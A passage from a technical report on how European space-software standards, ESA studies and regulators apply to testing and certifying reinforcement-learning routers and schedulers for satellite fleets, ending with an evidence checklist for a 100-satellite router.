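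The coverage measures that ECSS mentions for neural networks need more adaptation. They count how many neurons become active during testing. A Q-table has no neurons, but engineers can count how many of its entries the tests used. A fleet of 100 satellites with four neighbours each has 400 entries per destination. If the tests used 120, 70 per cent of the entries remain untested. Full coverage would not prove that the entries are right, because a test can use a poor entry and still deliver the packet by a long detour.

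The handbook's only general pass mark is for classification, in which a program assigns each input to a category. It uses the F1 score, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A fault detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of real faults that it finds. The F1 score combines the two. As a rule of thumb, a score above 0.9 is very good, and one below 0.8 is a reason to discard the detector. This could help an operator judge a detector that reports failures to a router. For example, a detector with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86 scores 0.90 but misses 14 per cent of faults. The router has no comparable score because there are often several acceptable next hops.

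ECSS also recommends testing under unfamiliar conditions, random sampling of rare failures, and testing with bit flips in the stored model, all described earlier. It considers mathematical proofs promising but difficult for all but simple networks, and advises engineers to confirm them by sampling. It doesn't specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate, so the customer has to set both.

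Engineers should repeat the tests after compressing a model to fit the satellite's computer. Suppose a Q-table holds 52.0 for the best neighbour and 51.8 for the next. If the compressed version stores only whole numbers, both become 52 and the router may choose either. This tie has little effect, but a larger rounding step could also merge entries whose routes differ greatly in delay. Some measurements, such as response time and power use, are valid only when taken on the final hardware.

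### How critical the software is

The amount of evidence in an ECSS project depends on the software's criticality category, which runs from A, the most critical, to D. The category follows from the worst effect of a failure and from whether something else can compensate for it. The handbook reproduces the rules from the ECSS standards:

| Worst effect of a failure | Category without a backup | Category with an adequate backup |
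|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor | D | D |

A backup can be hardware, other software or a procedure that people follow. A software backup receives the category in the middle column. For example, a learned router is in category B if its failure could end a communications mission. If a conventional program with stored routes can take over, the router drops to category C and the conventional program is in category B. The stricter requirements then apply to the conventional program, which engineers can inspect more easily.

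The handbook does not cover category A. A router that carries emergency calls could fall into that category if the operator's analysis finds that a failure could lead to deaths. The guidance would then apply only if an adequate backup lowered the router to category B.

The table doesn't settle how to categorise a policy shared across a fleet. Losing one satellite out of 100 may be only a minor degradation of the service, but if all 100 carry the same policy, one error in it could disable them all. An operator who assesses each satellite separately might therefore choose a category that is too low for the shared policy.

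ECSS recommends against using one learned model as the backup for another ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML"), in case both fail for the same reason. By this standard, the second-best entries in ConstellAI's Q-table are not an adequate backup for its first choices, because both come from the same training. Stored routes from Dijkstra's algorithm would be more independent, provided they don't depend on the same faulty information about links.

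### Analysing failures and building a safety cage

At a minimum, ECSS recommends a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways in which each part of the software could fail, then work out the immediate effect and the effect on the whole system. The handbook supplies a list of general failure modes for learned models. Applied to a router, they might look like this:

| Failure mode | Example for a router |
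|---|---|
| Function not performed | It returns no next satellite |
| Function performed wrongly | It sends a packet to a dead neighbour |
| Wrong timing | It answers after the link has closed |
| Too little input | One neighbour's link report is missing |
| Incorrect input value | A failed link still appears as working |
| Input out of range | A queue appears to be 130 per cent full |
| Wrong data type | It receives a 16-bit number instead of a 32-bit one |

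This exercise would probably have helped the team behind LIME, the satellite on which some readings arrived in the wrong columns and units. It is less suited to errors that arise between satellites. If satellite A sends a packet to B because of an old link report, and B sends it back because of a newer one, each decision looks reasonable on its own. Analyzing one router at a time could miss the loop, so the engineers also have to analyze several satellites together.

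If the analysis finds a failure that could end the mission or have worse consequences, the engineers should consider ways to prevent it. The handbook's main suggestion is a safety cage, a set of conventional checks and backups around the learned model, similar to the shields and monitors described earlier. For category B software, it advises limiting what the cage and the model share, including power, memory and data connections. Engineers should also examine the switch to the backup, because the system may pass through other unsafe states on the way.

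Another suggestion is to penalize the model during training when it comes close to the cage's limits. This fits Reed and colleagues' results for a policy that learned the limits before it received a shield. Whenever the cage rejects a decision, it should also record the model's inputs and outputs, which would avoid a gap like the one in LIME's early records.

### Monitoring and updating a policy in orbit

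The handbook addresses component failure most directly in its advice on operations. ECSS distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs move away from those used in testing, from behaviour drift, in which the right response to the same inputs changes. Its example of behaviour drift is a broken engine on a spacecraft whose controller assumes every engine works. A failed reaction wheel causes the same kind of drift for a scheduler, because charging may no longer work even though the policy's inputs look normal.

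A monitor that checks only the inputs would miss such a fault. The handbook therefore also recommends recording outputs and how close they come to the safety limits. For a scheduler, operators could also compare each command's expected effect with its actual effect. If charging normally adds 5 per cent to the battery but adds nothing three times in a row, the policy's assumptions are probably wrong.

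ECSS advises against training most models in orbit, because it takes special computing equipment and makes the results hard to check. It recommends sending data to the ground, retraining the model there and uploading the new version. Lozano-Cuadra and colleagues designed their routers to keep learning in orbit, which would go against this advice.

ECSS suggests introducing a new version gradually. In a shadow deployment, it runs beside the old one without controlling anything. In a canary deployment, it handles a small share of cases at first. A canary deployment of a router can create routing loops if the operator updates a few satellites at a time. Suppose the old tables send packets for satellite E from A to B and then to E, while the new tables send them from B to A and then to E. If only B has the new table, A sends a packet to B and B sends it back, even though either version would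 deliver the packet if both satellites used it.

The operator could avoid this by storing the old and new tables on every satellite and labelling each packet with the version to use. One per cent of packets could use the new tables on the first day and 10 per cent on the second. The handbook doesn't discuss this problem, which arises because a packet's route depends on decisions by many copies of the policy.

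### ESA's research on assurance methods

An ESA-funded study goes further than the handbook in linking test methods to criticality. The PASSIONS Consortium's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software* (2023) summarises the study's proposals for machine learning on board satellites. It mentions reinforcement learning as one of three types of machine learning but proposes no separate process for it.

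The consortium considers formal verification, testing and a safety cage mandatory for highly critical software. It considers simulation and other tests sufficient for less critical software, provided engineers also test the whole system. A learned router in category C, with a conventional backup in category B, might therefore need no formal proof of its own. The consortium's summary does not give the exact boundary between highly critical and less critical software.

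The consortium also tried existing verification tools on example problems, and the results suggest that its demand for formal proofs would be hard to meet. Each tool handled only certain kinds of network, and none was mature enough for industrial use. Methods for verifying a whole system looked more promising, but they did not yet fit into normal development work. A supplier who had to provide a formal proof for a large neural scheduler might therefore have no suitable tool. ECSS later advised weighing formal proofs against a safety cage in each case, which is easier to do.

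The PASSIONS Consortium also proposed separate reviews for data and for trained models, and quality measures with target values for each criticality level. It drafted changes to the relevant ECSS standards as they stood in 2023, and expected to reassess these drafts if the standards changed substantially. It had not yet applied its method to a real project.

A newer project by ESA, Airbus and the Polish company KP Labs aims to extend the ECSS handbook with a testing framework and detailed recommendations. Its three test cases are detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera and analysing images of the Earth. None involves scheduling or routing. The framework may still help with shared problems, such as finding inputs unlike those in training, but a learned scheduler would test other parts of the framework, such as how it deals with errors that build up over many decisions.

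### Guidance from aviation and practice at NASA

The ECSS handbook takes many of its definitions, including the one for reinforcement learning, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It also uses EASA's three levels of autonomy. A program assists people at level 1, works together with them at level 2, and acts more independently at level 3.

The EASA aviation guidance in the handbook's list of references fits a learned scheduler on the ground better than an on-board router, because it covers only level 1. A ground scheduler that proposes plans for people to approve could fit that level. A router forwards thousands of packets a second, too many for people to approve each decision, so it belongs at level 3, even though one of its mistakes usually matters less than an error in an aircraft.

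Aviation's numerical targets are also hard to apply to satellite fleets. ECSS quotes a requirement that a catastrophic event be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule for clean trials, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an event, or about 340,000 years. A fleet operator would need a target based on its own losses. For example, an operator that can accept ten seconds of interruption a month needs availability of about 99.9996 per cent.

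ECSS remarks that neither ESA nor space agencies outside Europe had finished standards for qualifying artificial intelligence, so each project set its own. Evidence that met the standards of one mission, such as Carruthers, may therefore not meet those of the next.

### Rules from regulators

Licensing authorities can affect a learned controller without mentioning it, because they regulate what happens to the satellite. SpaceX's half-yearly report to the FCC, for example, covers collision-avoidance manoeuvres and satellites that can no longer manoeuvre. A satellite lost because a learned scheduler drained its battery beyond recovery would matter to the regulator as much as one lost to a faulty part. A routing error that only delayed customers' packets would not appear among those losses.

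In 2020, the FCC revised its rules on orbital debris to ask licence applicants for a disposal success probability of at least 90 per cent for each satellite, with a goal of 99 per cent for large fleets. In a fleet of 100, these figures correspond to ten failed disposals and one. The stricter goal leaves little room for errors by a scheduler. Suppose faulty hardware already causes 0.8 per cent of satellites to fail before disposal. The scheduler and everything else can then add only 0.2 per cent. Over a life of five years, this is 0.04 per cent a year, and demonstrating it with clean trials would take

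3 / 0.0004 = 7,500

simulated satellite-years without a loss. The best published record for a learned scheduler described earlier, by Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, was 9.8 satellite-years. Most operators would find it easier to show that a conventional safe mode protects the satellite whatever the scheduler does.

One high-risk category in the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's preamble describes these as components that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function. A router is necessary for a network to function, so it probably falls outside this category. A learned monitor that shuts down equipment to prevent damage might fall within it. The Act's other categories and exemptions also matter, so an operator would need legal advice on its own system.

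The European Commission proposed a separate EU Space Act in 2025. *EU Space Act* (Domenjoud, 2026) introduced a workshop in Luxembourg on the role standards are expected to play under the Act. EU laws often let companies show compliance by following recognised standards. If the Space Act does the same, and the planned ECSS standard on machine learning becomes a recognised standard, its requirements could gain legal weight that the present handbook lacks.

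### What operators have asked for

Operators are well placed to decide how much delay or data loss is acceptable, because they know what their customers need. Eutelsat and Planet advised the ConstellAI project, but its failure tests compare learned and conventional methods with each other rather than with a pass mark from either company. The tests therefore show which method scored higher, but not whether either method was good enough to use.

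Operators' practice implies some requirements. Planet's recovery scripts need a ground contact of more than two minutes, so a learned scheduler that cut every contact to one minute would stop them from working. The 12-hour deadline in the Carruthers readiness test is a clear limit for a scheduler that retrains, although it applies to only one mission.

SpaceX's reported laser-link uptime is less useful as a requirement because it doesn't measure how well the router finds paths around broken links.

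An acceptance criterion for a learned router would have to specify a failure, a traffic load, a required result and a time limit. An operator might require that, at a stated traffic load, at least 99.9 per cent of packets arrive after the loss of any one satellite, and that normal delivery resumes within two seconds.

### An evidence list for a 100-satellite router

Engineers often organise evidence as an assurance case, a written argument that connects a claim about a system to the reasons for believing it. Suppose the claim is that losing any one satellite interrupts traffic for no more than two seconds. It depends on several smaller claims:

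- The neighbours detect the failure within one second.
- The router then finds a working route within half a second.
- If it doesn't, the backup takes over within another half-second.

If nobody has tested the detector, the main claim has no support, even if the router passed every test that gave it perfect information. This structure also shows which evidence to renew after a change. A new policy requires new evidence for the second claim, and possibly the third, but the evidence for the first may still be valid.

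Now imagine an operator with 100 satellites, each linked to four neighbours. It plans to use frozen Q-tables trained in a simulator, with stored conventional routes as a backup. It has placed the router in category C. With a table for each destination, the policy has 40,000 entries. For one arrangement of the satellites, the exhaustive search described earlier, with each satellite removed in turn and a packet sent between every remaining pair, takes

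100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200

checks, which an ordinary computer can complete. Longer outages, traffic and combinations of failures still require sampling.

The table lists the evidence this operator could collect. "Guidance" means the item is binding only if a contract includes it. "None" means there is no specific request for it in the ECSS handbook or the PASSIONS summary.

| Evidence | Document that asks for it | Force |
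|---|---|---|
| Criticality category, with reasons | ECSS software assurance standard | Contract |
| Range of failures, outages and traffic the router must handle | ECSS handbook | Guidance |
| Comparison of simulated links with measured ones | ECSS handbook | Guidance |
| Results on failures kept out of training | ECSS handbook, adapted from its advice on data | Guidance |
| Separate results for important groups of failures | ECSS handbook | Guidance |
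| Random trials with a stated confidence level | ECSS handbook, without a target | Guidance |
| Bit flips in the stored tables | ECSS handbook | Guidance |
| Tests of the final version on the satellite's computer | ECSS handbook | Guidance |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | ECSS handbook | Guidance |
| Conventional backup, with tests of the switch | ECSS handbook | Guidance |
| Records from orbit and a way to restore an old version | ECSS handbook | Guidance |
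| Formal proof | PASSIONS Consortium, for highly critical software only | Research proposal |
| Review of the reward for unintended incentives | None | – |
| Repeated training with different random seeds | None | – |
| Comparison with a planner that recomputes after each failure | None | – |
| Tests with late or missing failure reports | None | – |
| Loss of many satellites from a common cause | None | – |
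| Tests with old and new tables in use together | None | – |

Some of the items marked "none" are close to existing advice. ECSS notes that training the same model twice can give different results, but it doesn't ask suppliers to measure the difference. It recommends considering a conventional solution before choosing machine learning, but doesn't specify comparing the two when components fail. Its failure analysis includes incorrect inputs, which could lead engineers to test how the system handles late failure reports, but it doesn't call for that test.

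The operator can make any of these items binding by adding it to the contract with a number. For late failure reports, for example, it could require that no more than 0.1 per cent of packets are lost over an hour in which one satellite fails and its neighbours learn of this five seconds later. Five seconds is about 0.14 per cent of an hour, so if traffic is steady and no packets are lost for other reasons, the router would meet the limit only if less than about 72 per cent of packets normally passed through the failed satellite. A single satellite rarely carries that much of the fleet's traffic, so a limit for the whole fleet would be too lenient. The operator should apply the limit separately to each pair of places that exchange data, because one failed satellite may lie on the only route in use between them.
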